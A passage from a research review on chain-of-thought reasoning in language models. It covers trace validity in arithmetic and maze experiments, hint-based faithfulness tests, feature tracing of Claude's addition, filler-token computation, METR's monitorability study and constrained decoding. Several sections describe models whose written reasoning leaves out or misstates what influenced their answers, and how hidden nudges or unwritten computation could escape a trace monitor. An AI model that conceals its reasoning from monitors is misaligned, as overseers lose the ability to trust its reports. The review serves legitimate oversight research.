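More than half of the problems in the first column needed five operations or fewer, and the network could evidently solve most of those without writing anything down. The canned-peas model solved 96% of the five-operation problems but only 37% of the ten-operation ones. Beyond 15 operations, it did hardly better than always answering 0. The content of the trace mattered a lot on problems too long to solve in one pass.

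The shuffled traces show something different. Here the team scrambled the words, letters and numbers in the first part of each trace and left the rest alone. The "10%" refers to sentences. Because the scrambling stops at the end of a sentence, it affected 21% of the tokens. Although none of its traces passed the checker, this model matched the one trained on valid traces even on problems longer than any in training. (The small lead at 23 operations means nothing, since two runs of the same recipe can differ by ten points.)

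With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model still answered 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model without traces. So the scrambled text helped, or at least didn't stop the readable part from helping. In one example, two of the readable steps used the values 13 and 22 from the scrambled part, and both were correct. A reader could see where those numbers came from but not how the model got them.

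### Mazes where the wrong trace helps

In iGSM an irrelevant trace was slightly worse than none. The opposite happened when Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each trace was a log of a standard search algorithm called A-star, in a format that Lehnert and colleagues had used in *Beyond A* (2024). For each cell n, the algorithm adds the number of steps taken so far, g, to an estimate of the number remaining, h:

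f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

The estimated distance to the goal is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal is at (2, 5), an open cell at (2, 3) is one step from the start (g = 1) and an estimated two steps from the goal (h = 2), so its total is f = 3. The algorithm always continues from the candidate cell with the lowest total. The log lists each cell the algorithm adds to its candidates and each cell it finishes with, so a checker can replay the log and find the first illegal move.

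A model trained on correct logs found a legal path through 79.9% of new mazes, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid log. When the training logs were swapped so that each maze had a log from a different maze, the success rate was 83.3% and no log was valid. A model trained on paths alone succeeded in 10.0% of mazes. Swapped logs had a larger advantage on mazes with randomly placed walls, where the success rate was 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for correct logs.

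The experiment doesn't show why an irrelevant log helps so much. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one, and they found that training on a mixture of correct and swapped logs gave lower accuracy than training on either kind alone. The length of the logs may also help, since they run to thousands of tokens and the network can do more computation in its activations with each token. Training on paths that follow one symbol repeated to the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

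Puduppully and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why iGSM behaves differently. The unfamiliar mazes had new layouts on a grid of the same size, while the harder iGSM problems needed more steps in sequence, eventually more than a network can do without writing down intermediate results.

Valid reasoning also became rarer on harder mazes. In a separate test, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on mazes whose logs were at most 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of the correct paths had valid logs, compared with 51.8% on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

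Outcome-based reinforcement learning did not reliably make the logs more valid. For the model trained on correct logs of the random-wall mazes, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of the model's correct paths with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the first kind of maze, accuracy rose and validity stayed near 98%.

### The right employer for the wrong reason

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar experiment with words, using small models that had already learned ordinary language. In one example, the model reads a passage listing Morus Hasratyan's jobs and must say where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, which employed him from 1964 to 1975. A correct trace names the relation in time ("during") and quotes that fact, while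 an incorrect trace names the wrong relation and quotes an irrelevant fact. Training examples with either kind of trace end with the right answer.

After training on incorrect traces, a Llama model with about one billion parameters cited a job at an air force college in 1959 and then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". The overall results depended on the questions:

| Qwen3-1.7B, correct answers | Overlapping events | Web searches | Short logic stories |
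|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without traces | 60.3% | 3.4% | 97.9% |
| Trained on correct traces | 52.9% | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| Trained on incorrect traces | 63.9% | 20.3% | 95.2% |

On two of the three sets, the model did about as well or better without any trace. As with short iGSM problems, a model that can answer without a trace can write a wrong one and lose little accuracy. The model did better with correct traces than with incorrect ones on the web searches, the only set where traces made a large difference to this model.

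According to the abstract, correct traces led to correct answers for only 28% of test problems. The marking is strict, since a trace counts as correct only if every part of it is. In the Hasratyan example, a model trained on correct traces made a mistake that most readers would forgive. It called the relation "equal" instead of "during" but quoted the right fact and gave the right answer.

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate different kinds of trace. Readers found the rule-generated correct traces easiest to follow and the long traces from DeepSeek-R1 hardest. For most of the models, however, training on the R1 traces gave the best accuracy and training on the rule-generated correct traces gave the worst.

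### What remains of the case for planning

Ye and colleagues based their more favourable conclusion on three findings, and the later work affects each of them differently.

Ye and colleagues' models solved problems longer than any they had trained on. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every step was valid, so lucky answers can't have inflated the scores. They reported 76.8% on problems with 23 operations. Puduppully and colleagues followed the same method but got only 39.7% by that standard, and they don't explain the gap. Even 39.7% is far more than a model could achieve by memorising solutions to shorter problems, so the finding holds.

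The models also wrote the shortest possible solutions, leaving out unneeded quantities such as the walruses. Ye and colleagues took this as a sign that a model plans before it writes. But their training traces never contained an unnecessary step. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed everything in the problem, only 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% before. A short solution may therefore show only that the model has copied the style of its examples.

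A better test changes the question and keeps the facts the same. In training, the question was always about the quantity at the end of the chain, here the marsh's organs. If it is about a manatee's salivary glands instead, a model that plans should leave out the last two steps. In problems with 20 operations, changing the question raised the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. In larger problems with more irrelevant facts, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. The extra steps nearly always belonged to the chain for the original question.

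Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimality fails this test. The figures also allow a milder reading, because more than 90% of the traces still contained nothing unnecessary. A model that ignored the question and always continued to the original endpoint would have added steps almost every time. A model that followed the old chain but stopped at the new quantity would have added fewer, so the test doesn't measure exactly how much the model selects. The results show a habit left over from training, and probably some real selection as well.

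Third, Ye and colleagues trained probes, small models that predict a chosen property from the network's activations. Before the model had written its first step, a probe could identify which quantities the answer would need, with 98.7% accuracy at 20 operations. The probes also helped explain errors. In one test with changed questions, the models wrote 435 unnecessary quantities, and the probe had wrongly marked 267 of them as needed, although it was wrong on only about 5% of all quantities in such problems.

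Puduppully and colleagues did not repeat the probe experiments, so their results don't challenge this evidence. It suggests the network computes much of the plan before it writes, although a probe can find information the network never uses. The evidence also means an invalid trace doesn't prove the model failed to reason. None of the iGSM trace experiments measured faithfulness.

### Should anyone call it reasoning?

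Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude from this kind of evidence that researchers should stop calling the tokens before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking". They think these words encourage people to trust answers for bad reasons and to study things that may not exist, such as a moment of insight when a model writes "aha". They report that in their own experiment, people who saw a trace or a summary became more likely to accept wrong answers.

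They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text E that makes a correct solution more likely:

P(correct | T + E) > P(correct | T)

Training then teaches the model to produce a useful E for each task. This inequality doesn't require E to make sense to a person. If E is only for the model, developers could optimise it for accuracy alone, and even let the model use vectors that don't match any word. People who need to trust an answer should check it directly.

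The paper is more moderate than its title. It accepts that a trace can have a meaning people can interpret and objects only to assuming that it does. It also exempts messages to outside software, such as a command to run a program, because that software has to be able to process them.

The proposal works best where someone can check the answer, as with a path through a maze. It helps less with the uses of traces that Korbak and colleagues care about, because nobody can check a research plan for hidden sabotage by replaying its moves. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that depending on traces for safety is unwise until there is better evidence that they correspond to what happens inside the model. Korbak and colleagues also advise against depending on traces alone, so the two groups disagree mainly about whether readable traces are worth preserving.

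The inequality also doesn't show why a particular E works. For a long iGSM problem, traces with the right content helped far more than traces about canned peas. Both can fairly be called "useful text", so that label doesn't explain the difference.

Kambhampati is an author of all four papers that argue for a gap between answers and traces (the iGSM study, the maze study, the question-answering study and the position paper). The experiments use different tasks and models, but they are not as independent as work from separate groups would be. Other researchers have found related effects. Kambhampati and colleagues cite Li and colleagues, who trained a model on traces full of wrong mathematics and still saw large gains over the untrained version.

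### From small models to large ones

Small models trained from scratch learn only their task. A model pretrained on billions of sentences has already learned how words relate to one another and to facts, so it may not learn as readily to ignore the meaning of a trace. The best available comparison is in an appendix to the maze study, where Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model about 20 times larger than their own. They trained it on logs written in English sentences, all from one kind of maze.

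| Qwen3-8B trained on | Familiar mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct logs | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Logs from other mazes | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their earlier ones, because training on swapped logs raised the model's scores far above the 1.3% it got on familiar mazes before fine-tuning. But training on paths alone did at least as well on all three kinds of maze, so the swapped logs gave none of the benefit that was the most striking result in the small models. Correct logs gave a clear advantage on the long corridors. The team suspects that Qwen had already seen maze problems during its original training, which would explain why it needed so little help.

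Bhambri and colleagues found a similar change with model size. On the questions about overlapping events, incorrect traces produced better answers than correct ones in both small models, but slightly worse answers in Llama-3.1-8B (79.3% against 82.0%).

The loss of validity on unfamiliar problems carries over better. When Qwen3-8B had learned from correct logs, every correct path through the first two kinds of maze came with a valid log. In the caves, whose open spaces and loops were unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, only 33.7% of correct paths did. For ordinary language, Puduppully and colleagues cite an older experiment from 2022, in which Uesato and colleagues had people mark errors in written solutions to school mathematics problems. Training on final answers alone gave about as many correct answers as training on individual steps, but more of those correct answers came from solutions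 with wrong steps.

These results don't give a rate of invalid reasoning for today's leading models. Those models are far more capable than an eight-billion-parameter model, so some of their steps may be easier to trust. But developers also use them on the longest and least familiar problems, where the small models' reasoning became less valid. Measuring the rate would require hard tasks with steps that a program can check, and traces that the program can parse.

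## Does the written reasoning describe what the model computes?

A program can check whether a step in an iGSM trace follows from the problem, but it can't tell from the text whether the model reached its answer that way. To find out, researchers have to change something and observe the effect, or examine the activations. Each method detects some mismatches and misses others, which is one reason published estimates of faithfulness range from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

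### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the experimenter asks a question twice, the second time with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and the test expects a faithful trace to mention it:

mention rate = switched answers whose trace mentions the cue ÷ all switched answers

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt's example multiple-choice questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations argued for the wrong option on its merits and never mentioned the pattern. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points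 out, this result rules out the idea that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

Neither model had the long reasoning training of later systems. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had such training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues' revision of their 2025 paper.

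These rates depend heavily on the test. James Chua and Owain Evans, also in 2025, found that R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without R1's reasoning training. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that misleading hints had influenced, from 12 open-weight models. The models acknowledged the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in their answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. They must have acknowledged it in both in the remaining 32.3%, which means they did so in the reasoning in almost 88% of cases and in the answer in about a third.

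A low mention rate is more informative than a high one. A trace that omits a hint that changed the answer is incomplete, but one that mentions the hint may still omit other causes, and its remaining steps may have had nothing to do with the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that even a missing hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful. A network does many things at once, and any account in sentences has to leave some of them out, so the trace may be incomplete without being false. If so, they reasoned, the hint should turn up when the model tries again. For a model that mentions the hint in a share p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions it is

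1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

They estimated this chance from 128 attempts per question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a small Gemma model came close to 90% at 16 attempts, while two small Llama models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares beside the suggested options, extra attempts hardly raised the chance for any of the three.

A model that mentions the hint in only one attempt out of eight would have an 88% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The 90% result therefore shows that Gemma can put the professor's influence into words, but not that it usually does. A person usually sees only one trace, and at that rate the trace would leave out the influence seven times out of eight.

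### Damaging the trace

Researchers have also tested whether a model needs its trace. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut traces short, added mistakes to them, reworded them or replaced them with filler, then had the model answer from the altered trace. If the answer stays the same, the model evidently didn't need the part that was changed. Barez and colleagues give the example of a trace for √144, where deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" makes no difference because the model can still produce 12 from memory.

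*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al.) concludes that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied. But the test can't separate unfaithfulness from ability. A strong model may not need to write anything down to answer an easy question, so its answer stays the same when the written reasoning is damaged, even where a weaker model's answer would change. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a later re-examination of the measure whose title reflects this suspicion, also notes that the original trend wasn't a steady decline, since a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its traces more than both smaller and larger models in the same family did.

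An answer may also stay the same after a step is deleted even if that step mattered before, because a network often has several routes to the same result and another can take over when an experimenter blocks one. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because an edited trace can be so unlike the model's own writing that the unfamiliar text itself changes the answer. And a model may depend on text that describes nothing. The scrambled iGSM traces, for example, may have helped the models that wrote them.

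Sometimes no experiment is necessary, because the text contradicts itself. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found traces in which a model makes a mistake and later continues as if it hadn't. For example, a model might calculate the longest side of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 as 16, then add "the hypotenuse length of 13" to get the correct perimeter, 30. The written steps lead to 33, so the 13 must have come from somewhere other than those steps.

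Zaman and Srivastava combined hints with edits to find out how a hint reaches the answer. They took one trace written with the hint and one written without it, and swapped them between the two versions of the question. If P is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = P(hinted question, ordinary trace) − P(plain question, ordinary trace)

indirect effect = P(plain question, hinted trace) − P(plain question, ordinary trace)

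Suppose the hinted answer has a 10% probability without the professor's opinion. If adding the opinion but keeping the ordinary trace raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If leaving the opinion out but supplying the trace written under its influence raises it to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the traces did not mention the hint. So these traces helped determine the answer. In many settings, replacing the traces that failed the hint test with three dots also changed the answer in more than a fifth of cases, and in one setting it did so in 60%.

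The AI judge was poor at spotting mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones, so some traces counted as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots test using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

These results show that a trace can help cause an answer without naming the hint. This matters for a theory of how the model works, but a reader of the trace still doesn't learn that the hint influenced the answer. For example, if a loan applicant's postcode decided her case by shaping a paragraph about her income, reading that paragraph wouldn't tell her that her postcode mattered.

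### How a model adds 36 and 59

The most direct test compares the text with the activations. Jack Lindsey and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59 in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced which features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, influenced one another as it computed the answer, and found two parallel paths.

One path estimates roughly how large the sum of 36 and 59 is. It includes what Barez and colleagues call a lookup-table feature, for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and it places the sum somewhere in the nineties. The other path uses only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Together the two paths determine the answer. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

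When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. These steps correctly give 95, and a reader could use them to check the sum, but they don't describe how Haiku computed it. Barez and colleagues classify cases like this as "lossy, not false", which seems generous, since the explanation leaves out the two paths and also describes a carried digit that the researchers did not find.

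The mismatch probably arises because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations and separately learned to do addition by whatever method predicted the right next token.

Haiku gave this explanation after answering, so it is more like the stocking shoppers' accounts of their choices than like thinking aloud. It is weak evidence about a trace that the model writes before answering. If a model first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", later steps can use the 15 and the 1.

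In another case from the same study, Haiku wrote out its reasoning before answering a trigonometry problem that came with a hint that the answer was 4. Its derivation gave a cosine as 0.8 and the final result as 4. The activations showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. The written step may well have helped to produce the answer, but the model wrote it as if it had calculated the value from the problem. Neither reading the text nor testing what happens when the step is deleted would reveal that the model had worked backwards.

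Tracing features in this way gives more detailed evidence than the other two methods, but it takes more work. Barez and colleagues note that the most detailed techniques scale poorly and usually analyse one token at a time, while a step of reasoning can span many words. Less laborious methods, such as probes, can cover whole traces but give less evidence about causes.

### Answers settled before the text says so

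In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on its answer. They cut the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points and tried to predict the final answer from each partial trace in three ways. They applied a probe to the model's activations, made the model answer immediately, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor to read the partial trace and identify which option, if any, the model had settled on.

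On MMLU-Redux, exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA Diamond, a set of harder science questions, all three accuracies rose together for R1. The team measured the mismatch as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the trace. A value near zero means that the answer became detectable in the text and in the activations at the same pace.

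| Difference between probe and monitor | MMLU-Redux | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

GPT-OSS-120B still had a sizeable mismatch on the hard questions, so difficulty alone doesn't guarantee that the text keeps pace.

When R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted its answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same. On another question, about the programming language Python, the probe at first predicted an answer that would be right for Python 2. At the 38th step, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another option.

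Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of trace "performative", though a model that has a good guess and then checks it would produce the same pattern without any pretence. The checks rarely changed R1's answers. Stopping as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. The lost 3% may include cases in which checking would have caught a mistake.

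Phrases of doubt and sudden realisation appeared in 2.0% of steps in the R1 traces on MMLU where the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. This difference suggests that the phrases are not only a habit of style. But the team found no reliable link between an individual "wait" and a nearby change in the probe's reading. Reconsiderations tended to follow such changes for R1 on the recall questions, but to precede them for GPT-OSS-120B.

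### Working while counting to 100

A trace can also leave out the computation altogether. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that models could use the strings of dots mentioned earlier to solve problems they couldn't solve without the dots. This worked only after specially designed training, and only on problems whose parts a network can work on in parallel.

Newer models can benefit from filler text without that training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) told 13 models to answer arithmetic problems immediately. In one condition, they placed the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer. This filler was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any of them. The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the models.

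| | Nested arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Four-digit multiplication, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

The extra filler tokens give the network more positions at which to compute, which probably explains part of the gain but can't explain all of it. In one test on Qwen3-235B, filler still helped with multiplication when the experimenters kept those tokens from using any earlier text, including the question. The model couldn't have worked on the problem at those positions, and the filler may have helped by changing how the model distributed its attention.

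Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler helps a model follow a rule that doesn't show in its text. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. It did so in 33.5% of the required cases without filler and 44.5% with filler, while its multiplication stayed as accurate. Filler gave no significant gain on two harder rules. The odd-product rule is also easier than it looks, because a product is odd only when both factors are, so the last digits of the factors are enough to tell.

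These experiments show a capability under artificial conditions, since the experimenters supplied both the filler and the rule. Writing out the reasoning helps far more than filler does. Reinforcement learning on Qwen3-235B produced no benefit from filler that lasted into testing. In other runs, the reward favoured doing the work on one question in the text about another, but the model raised its score in easier ways and never hid the work.

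A count to 100 leaves out the multiplication entirely, so its problem is coverage rather than faithfulness. The most striking figures in the table are therefore in the columns without filler. GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers almost perfectly with no written working, so a monitor may have nothing to read for such a problem.

### "Neither necessary nor sufficient"

Barez and colleagues draw on most of these findings to argue that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". They use the wider definition of faithfulness mentioned earlier, which requires sound reasoning as well as an accurate report, although they concede that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

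The evidence mainly supports the claim that written reasoning is not sufficient for understanding a model. In hint tests, the reasoning omits some causes of the answer. Traces that contradict themselves still lead to right answers, and in the addition example the model neatly describes a method it did not use. Barez and colleagues expect such gaps to persist because a Transformer computes along many paths at once, while a text can present only one sequence of steps. The claim that written reasoning is not necessary depends on having other ways to understand a model, such as analysing its activations or designing networks that are easier to analyse. Those methods exist but are not yet enough to understand a leading model.

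They also surveyed 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and found that 21.7% had a method or a safety argument that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. The share was 14 of 35 for medical papers and 14 of 37 for papers on autonomous robots. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, with additional checks in the high-stakes fields. The survey didn't measure how often relying on traces led to a wrong conclusion.

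Barez and colleagues still recommend using traces for communication and monitoring, and testing them before treating them as explanations. They also accept that the text may be part of the computation on complex tasks, and that faithfulness therefore has to be judged task by task.

### When the clue itself is hard

In August 2025, METR argued that hint tests use the wrong kind of hint. A model can use "the answer is A" in a single pass through the network and doesn't need to write about it. Planning sabotage would take many steps, and a model would probably have to write some of them down because the network's serial depth limits how many steps it can do in one pass.

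METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* therefore used harder clues. The researchers chose mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. They wrote 131 clues, including a note in a software log that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. They counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if they estimated that the model had at most a 1% chance of working it out without writing anything.

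They also used two definitions of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream suggested multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This trace fails the strict definition because it doesn't disclose that the numbers came from the clue, but it passes the relaxed one because it includes every major step from the clue to the answer. A trace that attributes the 23 to divine inspiration fails both.

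The three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B) were not reliably faithful by the strict definition, even on hard clues. METR found only three plausible failures by the relaxed definition in 21,272 traces where the clue required written reasoning. Its researchers checked by hand only the traces that an AI judge had marked as failures, so the count omits any failures the judge missed.

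METR then tested whether a reader can tell that the model used a clue at all, which is the question that matters most to a monitor. OpenAI's o3 read each problem and trace without seeing the prompt. It correctly identified 99.3% of the traces that relied on a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It still identified about 99% of the traces that relied on the easiest clues, even though traces often didn't mention those clues.

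This last result shows that a trace can be unfaithful and still reveal that the model used a clue. But the test made detection fairly easy. The models couldn't solve the problems without the clues, so a trace that relied on one gave a correct answer without a solution leading to it. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. False alarms would also be a problem in ordinary use. If one trace in a thousand relied on something improper, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case.

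The two sides have mostly measured different things, so both can be right. Barez and colleagues studied influences that a model can easily absorb, such as a suggested answer, a pattern of letters or a memorised fact. METR's strongest evidence concerns influences that a model has to work out. The results of *Reasoning Theater* fit both findings, since R1's text kept pace with its activations on hard questions and lagged behind them on easy ones.

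Neither side's tests cover a hard task with a hidden influence that is easy to act on. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how such an influence could work. Long reasoning includes many choices that could reasonably go either way, and hidden information can tip some of them while each step still sounds plausible. A model comparing two job candidates might write a full and relevant assessment, use all of it, and still favour one because of the candidate's name. A detector that looks for gaps in the trace would find none. According to the post, such nudges could produce some harmful behaviour but not complex scheming, which would need more planning than a model can do without writing it out.

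Models differ in how much they can work out without writing it down. METR defined a hard clue by what each of its three models could do without written reasoning, and GPT-5.5's multiplication scores suggest that later models can do much more. A newer model may be able to use a clue without writing out the steps that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write, so METR's result has to be established again for each new model.

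## What is gained and lost by forcing reasoning into a formal language?

Researchers have to repeat tests of faithfulness for every new model because nothing makes a model's prose match its computation. Formal languages allow firmer control because software can stop a model from writing anything ungrammatical, calculate the answer from what the model wrote, or reject a proof with a gap in it. Each method gives a guarantee about only part of the reasoning.

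### Masking one token at a time

In constrained decoding, software holds a formal grammar and, before the model writes each token, works out which tokens could legally come next. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1 again. Suppose a model is writing a formula in logic and has just written "P":

| Next token | Model's probability | Legal? | After masking |
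|---|---|---|---|
| because | 0.70 | no | 0 |
| ∧ ("and") | 0.20 | yes | 0.67 |
| → ("implies") | 0.10 | yes | 0.33 |

The output will be well-formed, but the model was probably about to write an explanation, and it now has to continue from a symbol to which it had assigned a low probability.

Masking also checks only the next token. Suppose that, without a mask, the model would go on to finish a legal formula only a tenth of the time after "∧" but every time after "→". It would then choose "∧" and finish a legal formula with probability 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02, and do the same with "→" with probability 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. Among legal formulas, "→" should therefore appear five times in six, but masking chooses it one time in three. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes decoding methods that aim for the right proportions but can only approximate them.

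A grammar of this kind checks only form, so it would accept trace (b), "3 + 4 = 7".

### Does the format make models reason worse?

Most practical uses of constrained decoding involve JSON, a notation that puts text into labelled fields so that software can read it. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models of that period reasoned worse when they had to answer in such formats. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in plain text and 49% when the prompt specified JSON fields. Llama-3-8B fell from 75% to 49%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%.

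Those figures come from instructions in the prompt, without any masking. The team also tested a JSON mode, which it took to be a form of constrained decoding. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, every GPT-3.5 response in that mode put the answer before the reasoning, which could explain the poor scores. JSON mode often helped when the model only had to choose a label from a list.

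*Say What You Mean* is a rebuttal by Kurt from a company that sells software for constrained decoding. Kurt found that one of the JSON prompts included the instruction "You must use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, Llama-3-8B scored 77% on the letter puzzle with the mask and 73% without it, a difference of about six answers out of 150. This is decent evidence that masking does no harm, but weak evidence that it helps.

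Later work mostly supports Kurt's explanation. Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. In six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it cut another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost nothing when asked for a format. But GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics when a mask forced it to write XML, another notation for labelled text.

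Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the three unharmed models, but in *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that its accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON. Fan's much more demanding instructions ran to 1,774 characters and required separate fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. Haiku often ran out of tokens before it finished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy on the same problems. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

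Letting the model think first and format later recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) automates this by leaving the model free until it writes a trigger token, then switching on the mask. Models that write a chain of thought before their answer already do much the same.

The same team later proved that a mask on the final answer can't hurt if the grammar permits the correct one. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues hold the prompt and the reasoning fixed and show that

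P(correct, with mask) = P(correct, without mask) ÷ Z

Here Z is calculated by taking the share of probability that the grammar left in place at each token of the correct answer, then multiplying those shares together. Since Z is at most 1, the chance of a correct answer stays the same or rises. In the table above, if "∧" was the right token, its chance rose from 0.20 to 0.67. If "because" was the right token, the condition fails and the chance of a correct answer is zero.

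A rule imposed on the reasoning itself may remove good traces along with bad ones. When Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy generally rose, but it fell by 6.6 points for one small Qwen model on competition problems.

This dispute is less about logic than it seems, because the reasoning field in a typical JSON format accepts any text. The experiments mostly measure how much performance drops when ordinary prose is put inside JSON. We can learn little from them about what would happen if every reasoning step had to follow a rule.

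### A grammar with no room to think

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proved that some grammars limit which problems a model can solve. If a grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model must answer after a single pass through its layers. Earlier theorems show that a network with a fixed number of layers can solve only a restricted class of problems in one pass. Deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets is probably outside that class, although the proof depends on a widely believed conjecture about computation. As in the serial-depth argument, a model can solve this problem if it can write intermediate steps to use as working memory, which the yes-or-no grammar prevents.

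The theorem applies only to grammars that permit a finite number of texts, so it doesn't cover programming or proof languages, which have no longest text. For the paper's other main theorem, Banerjee and colleagues construct a model that writes its working as a string of fixed codes, each recording one step of an idealised computer, followed by an answer the grammar allows. Even under a grammar that forbids everything else, this model can carry out any computation whose number of steps grows polynomially with the length of the problem. So a strict notation needn't reduce what a model can compute, as long as the model can write enough of it. But the team designed this model specifically to work in codes, and a model trained on human prose may be much worse at reasoning in them.

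Their practical method, also called CRANE, alternates between free and constrained text. The prompt tells the model to put formulas between the markers << and >>, and the mask applies only between them. They tested nine open models on word problems in which letters replace the numbers, so that the answer is a formula. These are averages of the nine scores:

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Short answer, no mask | 27.0% |
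| Short answer, masked throughout | 28.3% |
| Free reasoning, no mask | 31.6% |
| Free reasoning, formulas masked (CRANE) | 36.7% |

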